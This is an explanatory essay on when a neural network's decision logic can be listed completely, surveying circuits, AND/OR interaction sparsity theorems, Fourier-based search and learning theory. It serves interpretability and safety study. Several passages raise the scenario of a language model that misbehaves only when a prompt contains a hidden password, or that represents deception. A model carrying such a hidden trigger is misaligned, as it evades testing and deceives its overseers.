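# When can everything a neural network does be written down as a complete list?

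## What it means to list a network's decision logic in full

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function does some task well. The trained network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Nobody writes the rules for doing this or can read them off the weights, which number in the billions in a modern language model. Interpretability researchers try to recover the rules after training. Most of their work aims at partial accounts, such as why one photograph got the label it did. Some researchers want a complete list of the rules, features or mechanisms a network uses, short enough for a person to go through in full. A network's decision logic is the set of rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, stated at some chosen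 level of description. The question is when anyone can write that logic down completely.

A complete list of a network's decision logic would let a developer draw conclusions about every input, including those never tested. If no entry in the list produced a dangerous answer, the developer would know that no input could produce one. Testing shows only how the network responds to the inputs tried. If a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, even tests on millions of prompts will very probably miss it.

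### The parts of a network

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Theoretical work usually uses the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are inputs to the next.

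Most language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector, and revises the vectors layer by layer. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while MLP layers, blocks of ordinary neurons, work on each position separately. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and interpretability researchers have analyzed it more often than most models. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

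To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, or switch it off, and see how the output changes. The crude way is to set its activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results that way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components depend on the average value of earlier ones, so they used that average instead of zero.

A feature is a property of the input that a network's components represent, such as a curve in an image, the gender of a noun, or a famous person. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations and shows that a network can hold more features than that space has dimensions, an arrangement it calls superposition. In its simplest example, a tiny network stores five features in two dimensions. The directions overlap, so one active feature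 also registers weakly as others, but this causes little error if features are seldom active together. Because of superposition, we can't list a network's features just by going through its neurons one at a time.

The best-known proposal to list everything comes from the same paper. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features", which would allow statements that begin "for every feature in this model". They had in mind subtle claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to find a model without a deception feature, since a model that represents the world will represent its unsavoury parts too. The idea is now called enumerative safety. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, objects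 that the danger often lies in high-level behaviour, which someone inspecting single features can overlook. This objection is weaker if the list also records how the features combine.

### Four things one could list

The most literal list goes by cases. For a given input every ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once one knows which are on, the whole network collapses into a single linear formula. Inputs with the same on/off pattern share a formula, so the network amounts to a finite list of regions with a formula for each. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons. Six neurons allow 64 patterns, of which seven occur, and the seven boil down to three rules:

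- output 0 if x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0;
- output −x if 0 < x < y;
- output −y in every other case.

For a network this size, that list is complete, but making one gets harder as networks grow. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), so no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average number per unit of volume by roughly (TN)^d / d!, where N is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs (at most N) and T a constant. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space held about N²/2 regions, or some 1,800 for a network of sixty neurons.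 But the images have 784 pixels, and across the full input space the bound for sixty neurons is 2^60, the number of possible on/off patterns.

A second kind of list leaves the inside of the network alone and records how parts of the input work together. The parts might be words or patches of an image. An analyst masks some of them, replacing them with a neutral baseline value, and sees how the output changes. An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every part in some set S is present; an OR interaction needs at least one of them. The number of parts in S is the interaction's order. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, write the network's output on a masked input x′ as a sum of such effects:

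h(x′) = Σ I_S^and · [all of S present in x′] + Σ I_S^or · [some of S present in x′]

Each number I_S is the strength of one interaction. An interaction is salient if its strength exceeds a chosen threshold, and the list is short if few interactions are salient.

A third kind of list consists of internal features or neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that single neurons in large language models rarely match a clean feature, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which partly restores the case for using neurons.

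Finally, there are circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other name to the output. A circuit like this comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation, but it covers only one behaviour.

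### What would make a list complete

Here, a complete list means a finite list of parts that reproduces the network's output, within a stated error, on every input in a stated domain. To be useful, the list must also be small enough to inspect, and there must be some way to check that nothing is missing. Without the size requirement, the network's own weights would qualify even though there are too many to inspect, because they reproduce the output perfectly on all inputs and leave nothing out.

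The domain is the easiest thing to leave vague. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and some of the heads attended to words in a way that the analysis did not cover. They had offered the circuit as an account of the template sentences, so this is not a fault in it, but a reader who took it as an account of how the model handles names would have been mistaken. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separately tests whether components chosen using some prompts still work on prompts that were not used to choose them.

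Wang and colleagues measured their circuit's faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and got 87%. That figure compares averages over many sentences, so a circuit could score well and still be wrong on particular sentences. A score can also be too high. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 189 heads alone outperform the intact model, which is an error if the aim is to reproduce what the model does.

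Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition that puts most of these pieces in one place. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit, with every component outside it fixed at a constant α. The circuit passes if

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here Z is the domain, a union of small balls around chosen inputs, and δ is the permitted error. A program called a verifier checks the condition by trying to prove that, for every input in Z, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by no more than δ. On image classifiers, circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them lie close to the chosen images.

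Their account of size is complicated by the fact that two exact lists for the same network can differ in length even when no component can be dropped from either. They describe a toy network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1). The first component copies the input x₂, the second copies x₁, the fourth computes x₁ XOR x₂, and the network as a whole outputs x₂. The first component alone reproduces the network's output on all four possible inputs, and so do the second and fourth together.

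Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty in practice. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and outputs yes if either does. A list that contains only one of them reproduces the output perfectly, but switching off that circuit in the model leaves the behaviour intact. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the correct name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Their completeness test therefore removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still match. There are exponentially many subsets to test, so they sampled. Random subsets revealed no problem, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the mismatch reached 87% of the original effect.

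Either circuit is enough to support a claim about the outputs of an unaltered network. The missing one matters if someone edits or retrains the network, or wants to know how it produced the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of redundancy as the field's deepest problem and recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. It also collects cases in which standard methods, including circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a list still needs to be tested even if it looks sensible.

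### One input or all inputs

Much of the confusion about complete lists comes from mixing up a list for one input with a list for all inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. A small Boolean function shows how much the two can differ. It takes three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1.

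| a | b | c | Output | Masked version of (1, 1, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the output at (1, 1, 0) and uses 0 as the baseline value. Masking can turn a or b off, and c is already off, so the input and its masked versions take up four of the eight rows. On those rows, the single entry a AND b, with strength 1, reproduces the function exactly. This is a local list, meaning that it holds for one input and its masked versions. It is short, but it omits c, which can turn the output on by itself. If c stood for the presence of a secret password, the analyst would not learn from this list that the password turns the output on.

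A global list has to hold on all eight rows of the table. Written as AND interactions, it needs three entries: +1 for a and b together, +1 for c, and −1 for all three together, to correct for double counting. An analyst who started from (1, 1, 1) would have found all three, because the masked versions of that input fill the whole table. This works only when each input has just two values. A word in a prompt has tens of thousands of possible replacements, and masking covers only one of them.

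Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) formally define the distinction in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A set of inputs is a local sufficient reason for a decision if holding those inputs fixed determines the output, whatever values the others take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds from every starting point. At (0, 0, 0) in the example, a and c suffice locally, as do b and c, but only all three suffice globally. Bassan et al. prove that the smallest global set is unique but that a function can have exponentially many minimal local ones, so two analysts can give different and equally correct explanations of the same decision.

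The truth table meets three of the four requirements. It covers every input, it has no error, and anyone can check that no row is missing. It fails on size, since n yes/no inputs need 2^n rows, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Text needs even more rows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and checked them on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Four numbers was the longest sequence they could check this way. The full check took around 2^47 arithmetic operations and established an average accuracy of 99.9%. Using what they understood of the mechanism, they cut the work to 2^25 operations but could then guarantee only 95% accuracy; at 2^21, the guarantee fell to 70%.

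The useful question is when a list much shorter than the table exists, and when anyone can find it. Such a list may not exist. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, too many for most of them to have short descriptions. Trained networks are not random functions, so they may have shorter lists. Even for a function with a short description, the length of the list depends on what kind of entries it uses. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, takes one sentence to describe at any size, but writing it as a sum of AND interactions requires an entry for every one of the 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of inputs.

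Zhang and colleagues ask whether a network's inference logic can be explained "exhaustively and concisely", and answer that for a broad class of networks it can, by a small number of AND and OR interactions. They grant that such an explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. It is also local. In their experiments on language models, they choose ten words or phrases from a prompt and match the model's output on the 2^10 ways of masking them. Elhage and colleagues had warned in 2022 that explanations this limited in scope would not be enough for safety, because a claim about what a model will never do has to hold for all inputs, including kinds absent from its training data.

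## Proofs that some networks use few interactions between inputs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made the most ambitious attempt to prove that short lists exist. Its lists consist of interactions between parts of an input. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that a few interactions account for nearly all of the output in many trained networks. The group has since published proofs that this must happen under certain conditions. The proofs cover one input and its masked versions, so at best they give a local list.

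### Computing an interaction

Take an input with n parts, such as ten words from a prompt, and call the full set of parts N. For any subset T, mask everything outside T, run the network and record the output v(T). In this work the output is usually the log odds of the correct label or of the predicted next word. Let u(T) = v(T) − v(∅), the change from the output with everything masked. The Harsanyi interaction, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in game theory in 1963, is

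I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T), summed over every subset T of S.

For a single part, this is u. For a pair, it is u({1,2}) − u({1}) − u({2}), which is what the two parts contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. For three parts, the formula starts with u of all three, subtracts u of each pair, and adds back u of each single part.

Suppose a network outputs 2 when parts 1 and 2 are both present, plus 1 when part 3 is present.

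| S | u(S) | I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 0 |

The last row comes from 3 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0. Two of the seven interactions are non-zero, and they are the two rules that define the network.

The Harsanyi formula measures AND interactions. For OR interactions, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use

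I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(N∖T), again summed over every subset T of S,

where N∖T means all the parts outside T. Their example is a film review containing the words "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make the review negative. They prove that this is the only formula that lets OR effects alone reproduce the output on every masked input. The Harsanyi formula is likewise the only one that works for AND effects alone.

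Either AND or OR interactions are enough by themselves, so a method that uses both has to choose how to divide each output between them. Li and Zhang split the output v for each masked input into an AND share, v/2 + γ, and an OR share, v/2 − γ, with a separate γ for each masked input. They then choose the γ values that minimize the sum of the absolute strengths of all interactions, which tends to push many strengths to zero. They also let the reproduced outputs differ slightly from the real ones, which shortens the list further.

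### Exact matching holds for any function

The group's papers put a lot of weight on the fact that the interactions reproduce the network's output on all 2^n masked inputs. Ren, Li and colleagues conclude from it that their list encodes the same logic as the network. But the match is an algebraic identity:

u(S) = Σ I(T), summed over every subset T of S.

We can show this by substituting the definition of I(T) and collecting the terms that contain u(L) for some fixed L inside S. If S has r parts that L lacks, the coefficient of u(L) is the alternating sum of binomial coefficients C(r,0) − C(r,1) + C(r,2) − …, which equals (1 − 1)^r. This is zero unless r = 0, which means L = S, so only u(S) remains.

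This argument holds for any table of numbers, whether or not a network produced it. If someone filled a table with 1,024 random numbers, one for each way of masking ten words, the interactions would reproduce it perfectly, because they are the same information written in different coordinates. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the worry that, with other explanation methods, a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns. I think this worry applies just as much to interactions.

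Sparsity is different, because fifty AND and OR effects generally can't reproduce a table of random numbers, which has about a thousand independent entries. If fifty effects are enough for a trained network, that reflects how the network responds to masking and can't be only a product of the fitting method, even though the method favours short lists.

### What the first theorem assumes

The first proof of sparsity is by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. Write ū(m) for the average of u over all the ways of leaving exactly m parts unmasked. They assume:

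- **An order limit.** I(S) = 0 whenever S has more than M parts, for some M smaller than n.
- **Monotonicity.** ū(m) never falls as m rises, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
- **Slow decline.** For some constant p > 0, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, masking half the parts costs at most half the average confidence; with p = 2, it costs at most three quarters.

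The three-part network above satisfies all of them. Its averages are 0, 1/3, 4/3 and 3, which equal m²/3, so M = 2 and p = 2.

Ren and colleagues justify the order limit by arguing that an AND among 100 parts would vanish if any one of them were masked, and they regard such a fragile pattern as overfitting. But when they compared the theorem with language models, they used ten words and set M to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. The result in that comparison therefore depends mostly on the other two assumptions. One of these, monotonicity, held for most but not all of the sentences they tested.

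The slow-decline assumption also excludes some networks that have very short lists. If the output depends only on a single AND of two words, the list has one entry, but ū(1) is zero and ū(2) is positive, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. The assumptions are meant to be sufficient for sparsity, but they are not necessary.

### From averages to a count

The proof works with totals. Let A_k be the sum of the effects of all interactions of order k. If someone picks m of the n parts at random, a given set of k parts lies inside the selection with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The average output is therefore

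ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A_k, summed over k from 1 to M.

Monotonicity keeps the left side at or above ū(0) = 0, and slow decline with m′ = 1 keeps it at or below m^p · ū(1). Setting m to n, n − 1, …, n − M gives M + 1 equations in M unknowns, and Ren and colleagues show that these equations determine every A_k. The limits on the averages therefore limit each total A_k to order n^(p+δ), in units of ū(1).

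A total is not yet a count, since twenty effects of +1 and twenty of −1 add up to zero. Ren and colleagues handle this with a cancellation ratio,

η_k = Σ I(S) / Σ |I(S)|, with both sums over the sets of k parts.

The ratio is 1 or −1 when all the effects have the same sign, and 0 when they cancel exactly. The absolute strengths at order k therefore add up to |A_k|/|η_k|. Every salient interaction has a strength of at least τ, the chosen threshold, so the number of them at order k is at most

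|A_k| / (τ|η_k|), which is of order n^(p+δ) / (τ|η_k|).

If a network handles masked inputs badly, p is large and the bound is looser. A lower threshold also loosens the bound. The exponent includes a correction, δ, for which the theorem gives no fixed value. How large δ can be depends on a weighted sum of the leading coefficients at different orders, and the proof shows only that this sum isn't zero. If a large positive total at one order nearly cancels a large negative total at another, the sum can be tiny and δ large.

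Ren, Zhang and colleagues later restated the bound as n^ξ/τ and estimated that ξ is between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. An exponent of about 2 still allows every pair of words to interact, because there are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The bound does restrict interactions among larger sets of words, because the number of possible sets grows much faster with n. On ten-word inputs to three language models, the bound averaged between about 180 and 290 interactions, several times the number found.

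The three assumptions don't guarantee a short list by themselves, because positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, ten parts could each have an effect of +1 on their own, while at every order from two to nine, half the sets have an effect of +1 and the other half −1, with one set at zero where the number of sets is odd. The added effects cancel in every average, so ū(m) = m, and all the assumptions hold with M = 9 and p = 1. Yet 1,020 of the 1,023 possible interactions are non-zero and equally strong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because η_k is zero at orders two to nine and the formula then gives no bound. To guarantee a short list, one also has to know that positive and negative effects don't mostly cancel.

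### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues drop both the order limit and the exponent p. They keep monotonicity and add a smoothness condition, which stops the average output from bending sharply as more parts are unmasked. On a scale where the output is 0 with everything masked and close to 1 with nothing masked, they require

|ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. Rescaled to end at 1, the averages of the three-part network are 0, 1/9, 4/9 and 1. Both of its second differences are 2/9, so C = 2/3 is enough.

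The bound on the number of salient interactions is U = M/(ηε), where ε is both the permitted error and the threshold for salience. M is the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of the order totals, for AND and OR interactions together, that would reproduce the sequence of averages to within ε. It is unrelated to the order limit in the 2023 theorem. The ratio η again measures cancellation, this time over all orders at once. If the totals attain the minimum, the individual strengths add up to M/η, so no more than M/(ηε) of them can exceed ε.

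There is no formula for M in terms of n, C and ε. For each setting of the three, Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 sequences of averages that meet both conditions, solve the minimization for each, and report the 95th percentile. This shows that M is small for most sequences drawn this way, but it doesn't rule out a large M for the others, and trained networks may not produce typical sequences. For a particular input, an analyst can easily check whether M is small by estimating the network's own averages from a sample of masked inputs and computing M from those.

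η is harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues measure it, finding means of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and say that they have not derived its distribution. But measuring η on an input requires the strengths of all the interactions, and anyone who has those can simply count the salient ones. The bound helps to explain why lists come out short when cancellation is mild. It can't certify in advance that a new input has a short list. The function with 1,020 equally strong interactions passes both of the 2026 conditions as well, since its averages lie on a straight line.

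### Functions without a short list

Ren and colleagues describe several cases in which the interactions are not sparse. The clearest is parity, which needs an AND interaction for every set of parts. With three parts, each single part has an effect of +1, each pair has −2, and the triple has +4. The size doubles with each order, so with ten parts the interaction among all ten is −512. The average output goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as the number of parts present rises from zero to three, which breaks monotonicity. A small network trained to judge the parity of ten-digit sequences reached 100% accuracy on its training data with p between about 10 and 20, compared with around 0.9 to 1.5 for language models.

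They set parity aside as untypical of classification because, they say, it involves no inference patterns. That seems hasty to me, since parity follows a definite rule.

A wide OR has the same problem. For two parts, "at least one is present" equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is masked. For m parts the expansion has 2^m − 1 terms, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten patches, this takes 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction, which is a good reason to allow both kinds.

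Some functions that a network might plausibly compute have no short formula even when both AND and OR interactions are allowed. One example is a majority vote that outputs 1 when at least five of nine parts are present. It needs 256 interactions if written with AND interactions alone, one for each set of five or more parts, and the interaction among all nine has a strength of 70. It also needs 256 if written with OR interactions alone.

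Noise can also make a network with a short underlying list look as if it had a long one. I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, so if each output contains independent random noise, the variance of the noise in I(S) is 2^|S| times that of a single output. At order ten, the standard deviation is 32 times as large, so 1% noise in the outputs becomes 32% noise in the interaction. This is the main reason for the error allowance, which Zhang and colleagues set at 2% of the average difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs. Real effects smaller than the allowance can disappear along with the noise.

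### Sparsity depends on the vocabulary

Parity has a short description if the parts are coded differently, with z = +1 for a part that is present and −1 for one that is masked. Any function of n parts can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of the z's, called its Fourier expansion. Parity needs only one product, that of all the z's, because its value depends only on whether the number of masked parts is odd or even. However, an AND of ten parts now needs every possible product of its ten z's.

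| Function of ten parts | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| At least one present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| An odd number present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

(The counts leave out constants.)

So whether a network uses few interactions always depends on which kinds of interaction the list can include. A long list of AND and OR interactions doesn't show that the network's logic is complicated, because adding another kind may make the list much shorter. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does.

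If a function has no AND interactions above order M, it has no Fourier or OR terms above order M either. For the Fourier form, this is because z = 2x − 1, so switching between the AND and Fourier forms can't change the largest number of parts multiplied together in any term. A limit on order is therefore a more robust claim than a count of terms, though it still depends on what the analyst counts as a part and how masking works.

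Masking replaces parts of the input with baseline values, which the analyst has to choose. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends partly on this choice. They start with the average of each input variable, then adjust the values slightly to make the list shorter. The identity guarantees a perfect match under any baseline, so we can't use the quality of the match to judge which baseline is right. Two analysts could mask the same words of the same prompt with different baselines and get different lists that are both exact.

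### Why training might favour low orders

The theorems assume that a network responds to masking in a certain way, but they don't explain why training would produce such a network. Learning theory partly explains this, mostly through experiments and proofs about functions of bit strings.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, start from average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity of n bits it is n, because flipping any bit changes the output. For majority it grows like √n, and for the function FIRST, which copies the first bit, it is 1. When outputs are ±1, average sensitivity equals the average order of the terms in the Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients, so a bias towards low sensitivity is a bias towards low orders.

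"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be fragile to small changes in its weights. Attention tends to average over positions, so changing one of n bits has only a small effect. For that change to flip the output, the network has to magnify small differences, which it can do in layer normalization, a step that divides activations by their own spread. If the spread is close to zero, the magnification is very large, and a slight change in the weights alters it a lot. For parity, even arbitrarily small random changes to the weights eventually ruin the output as inputs get longer, so training has to find weights within a very small region.

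Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect grew steadily with input length for parity, but for majority and FIRST it stayed orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also trained networks on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions and let them fill in the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

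*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) distinguishes what transformers can represent from what they learn. It shows that no one-layer transformer can compute parity on inputs of every length, because the average sensitivity of such a transformer can grow only slightly faster than √n. But it also constructs a four-layer transformer that does compute parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links the difficulty of parity to how transformers can solve it, by memorizing in an MLP layer a function that alternates between odd and even. Higher-order functions then need larger weights, and the loss should curve more sharply around the solution.

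A bias against sensitive functions supports the order limit less than it first appears, because a function can have high order and low average sensitivity. An AND of ten bits has order ten, but flipping one bit changes its output only if the other nine are all present. Its average sensitivity is 20/1,024, or about 0.02, which is far below that of FIRST. The bias therefore gives no reason to expect that a network lacks rules of this kind, such as one that detects a ten-word password.

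In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study how sensitivity varies from input to input, as well as its average. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs. Functions with too few inputs where no single flip matters take up zero volume in the space of weights. These include parity, where every flip always matters, and FIRST, where flipping the first bit always matters, even though FIRST has only a single interaction of order one. The result does not rule out majority, which transformers learned reliably in their experiments. The proof is about very long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin report that transformers learn FIRST well at ordinary lengths. Majority on nine inputs has hundreds of interactions but is easy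 to learn, so ease of learning is a poor guide to the length of the AND–OR list.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including the one based on sensitivity, with the behaviour of trained models. None of the seven fits all the results. Small transformers learned majority and still worked on inputs longer than those in training. On parity they failed to fit even the training data, which points to an obstacle in the training process. Hahn and Rofin did get some transformers to learn parity on 25 bits, so the obstacle can sometimes be overcome. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution, and they note that it doesn't cover how training proceeds or models in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Most current language models are of that type.

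The difficulty also largely disappears when a model can write down intermediate steps. To find the parity of a long string, it can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way remained robust to small weight changes at lengths of around 300. A model that reasons in text can therefore compute a high-order function of its prompt through low-order steps, and interactions measured on one predicted word would show only one of these steps.

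Other work studies how long training takes. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function from its Fourier terms. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, because each term adds one new input. The single term z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4. Abbe et al. conjecture that a standard network with n inputs needs about n^(L−1) training steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps when L is 1. With 100 inputs, that is a hundred steps for the first function and a million for the second, ignoring constant factors.

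This is because training relies on correlations. At the start of training, a network can detect that the output is related to z₁, and once it has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ becomes easier to detect. If the function contains only z₁z₂z₃z₄, the network has to find all four inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. The general conjecture, which excludes a negligible set of exceptional functions, remains unproven.

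The theory explains why training tends to find low-order terms early, but it doesn't limit the order of the terms a network can learn. In one simulation by Abbe and colleagues, a network with 100 inputs learned all four terms of its target, which had orders 1, 5, 9 and 14, in turn. An AND of ten inputs has leap 1 because its Fourier expansion contains every product of those inputs, including the single inputs. Its leap therefore doesn't indicate that it is difficult to learn, although each of its coefficients is tiny.

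A network can also be learning a high-order rule while its loss curve is flat. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which standard networks learned the parity of k inputs out of n after roughly n^O(k) steps. The loss dropped suddenly, but the signal that caused the drop had been growing before it was visible in the curve.

Measurements during training also suggest that the order of a network's interactions depends partly on how long it has been trained. Ren, Zhang and colleagues find that an untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions, and that training then changes them in two phases. The first phase removes these interactions and strengthens low-order ones. The second adds interactions of steadily increasing order, and begins at about the point where the network starts to perform better on training data than on new data. The medium-order interactions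 at the start may simply result from the formula, since with ten parts and purely random outputs, the total strength of the interactions would peak at order six. The later rise in order is harder to explain this way, and it means that a network trained for longer may satisfy the order limit less well.

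## When finding every rule is computationally feasible

A network can have a short list of rules that nobody can find. The theorems on sparse interactions limit how many interactions are salient, but they don't identify the salient ones or give a way to show that none is missing. For a ten-word prompt, an analyst can run the network on all 1,024 masked versions and compute every interaction. A hundred-word prompt has about 10^30 masked versions, so a practical method has to find the few salient interactions by looking at a tiny fraction of those versions.

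### A search that finds every large coefficient

In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin introduced such a method in cryptography for the Fourier expansion, the weighted sum of products of ±1 inputs. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour then extended it to real-valued functions with several large coefficients, according to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016).

The analyst picks a threshold θ and can run the function on any inputs, with each run counting as one query. With probability at least 1 − δ, the search returns a list containing every coefficient of size θ or more. The list has on the order of 1/θ² entries, none smaller than θ/2 (*Approximating Sumset Size*, 2021). For any function with outputs between −1 and 1, the number of queries is n log n times a polynomial in 1/θ and log(1/δ) (*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm*, 2025).

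Take a function with four inputs that copies z₁ when z₃ is +1, copies z₂ when z₃ is −1, and ignores z₄. Its expansion is

f = ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₁z₃ − ½z₂z₃.

Suppose the analyst doesn't know this and wants every coefficient of size 0.4 or more. There are 16 possible products, counting the empty one. The search sorts them into buckets and estimates each bucket's weight, which is the sum of the squared coefficients in it. A bucket that weighs less than 0.4² = 0.16 can't contain a coefficient as large as 0.4, so the search discards it. It splits the others and continues.

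| Round | Split by | Kept (weight) | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contains z₁? | with z₁ (½), without z₁ (½) | none |
| 2 | contains z₂? | z₁ but not z₂ (½), z₂ but not z₁ (½) | both, neither |
| 3 | contains z₃? | z₁ (¼), z₁z₃ (¼), z₂ (¼), z₂z₃ (¼) | none |
| 4 | contains z₄? | the same four products, without z₄ (¼ each) | the four with z₄ |

The analyst can estimate a weight without knowing any of the coefficients. For the bucket of products that contain z₁, draw random values for z₂, z₃ and z₄ and run the function twice, with two independent random values of the first input, z₁ and z₁′. Multiply the two outputs together and then by z₁z₁′. If z₃ is +1, the outputs are z₁ and z₁′, so the result is always 1. If z₃ is −1, both outputs equal z₂ and the result is z₁z₁′, which averages to zero. The overall average is ½, the weight of the bucket. After k rounds, the general formula is

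weight of S = average of f(x, y) · f(x′, y) · χ_S(x) · χ_S(x′).

Here S is the set of inputs among the first k that the products in the bucket contain, and χ_S is the product of those inputs. The settings x and x′ of the first k inputs are independent, while both runs use the same setting y of the remaining inputs.

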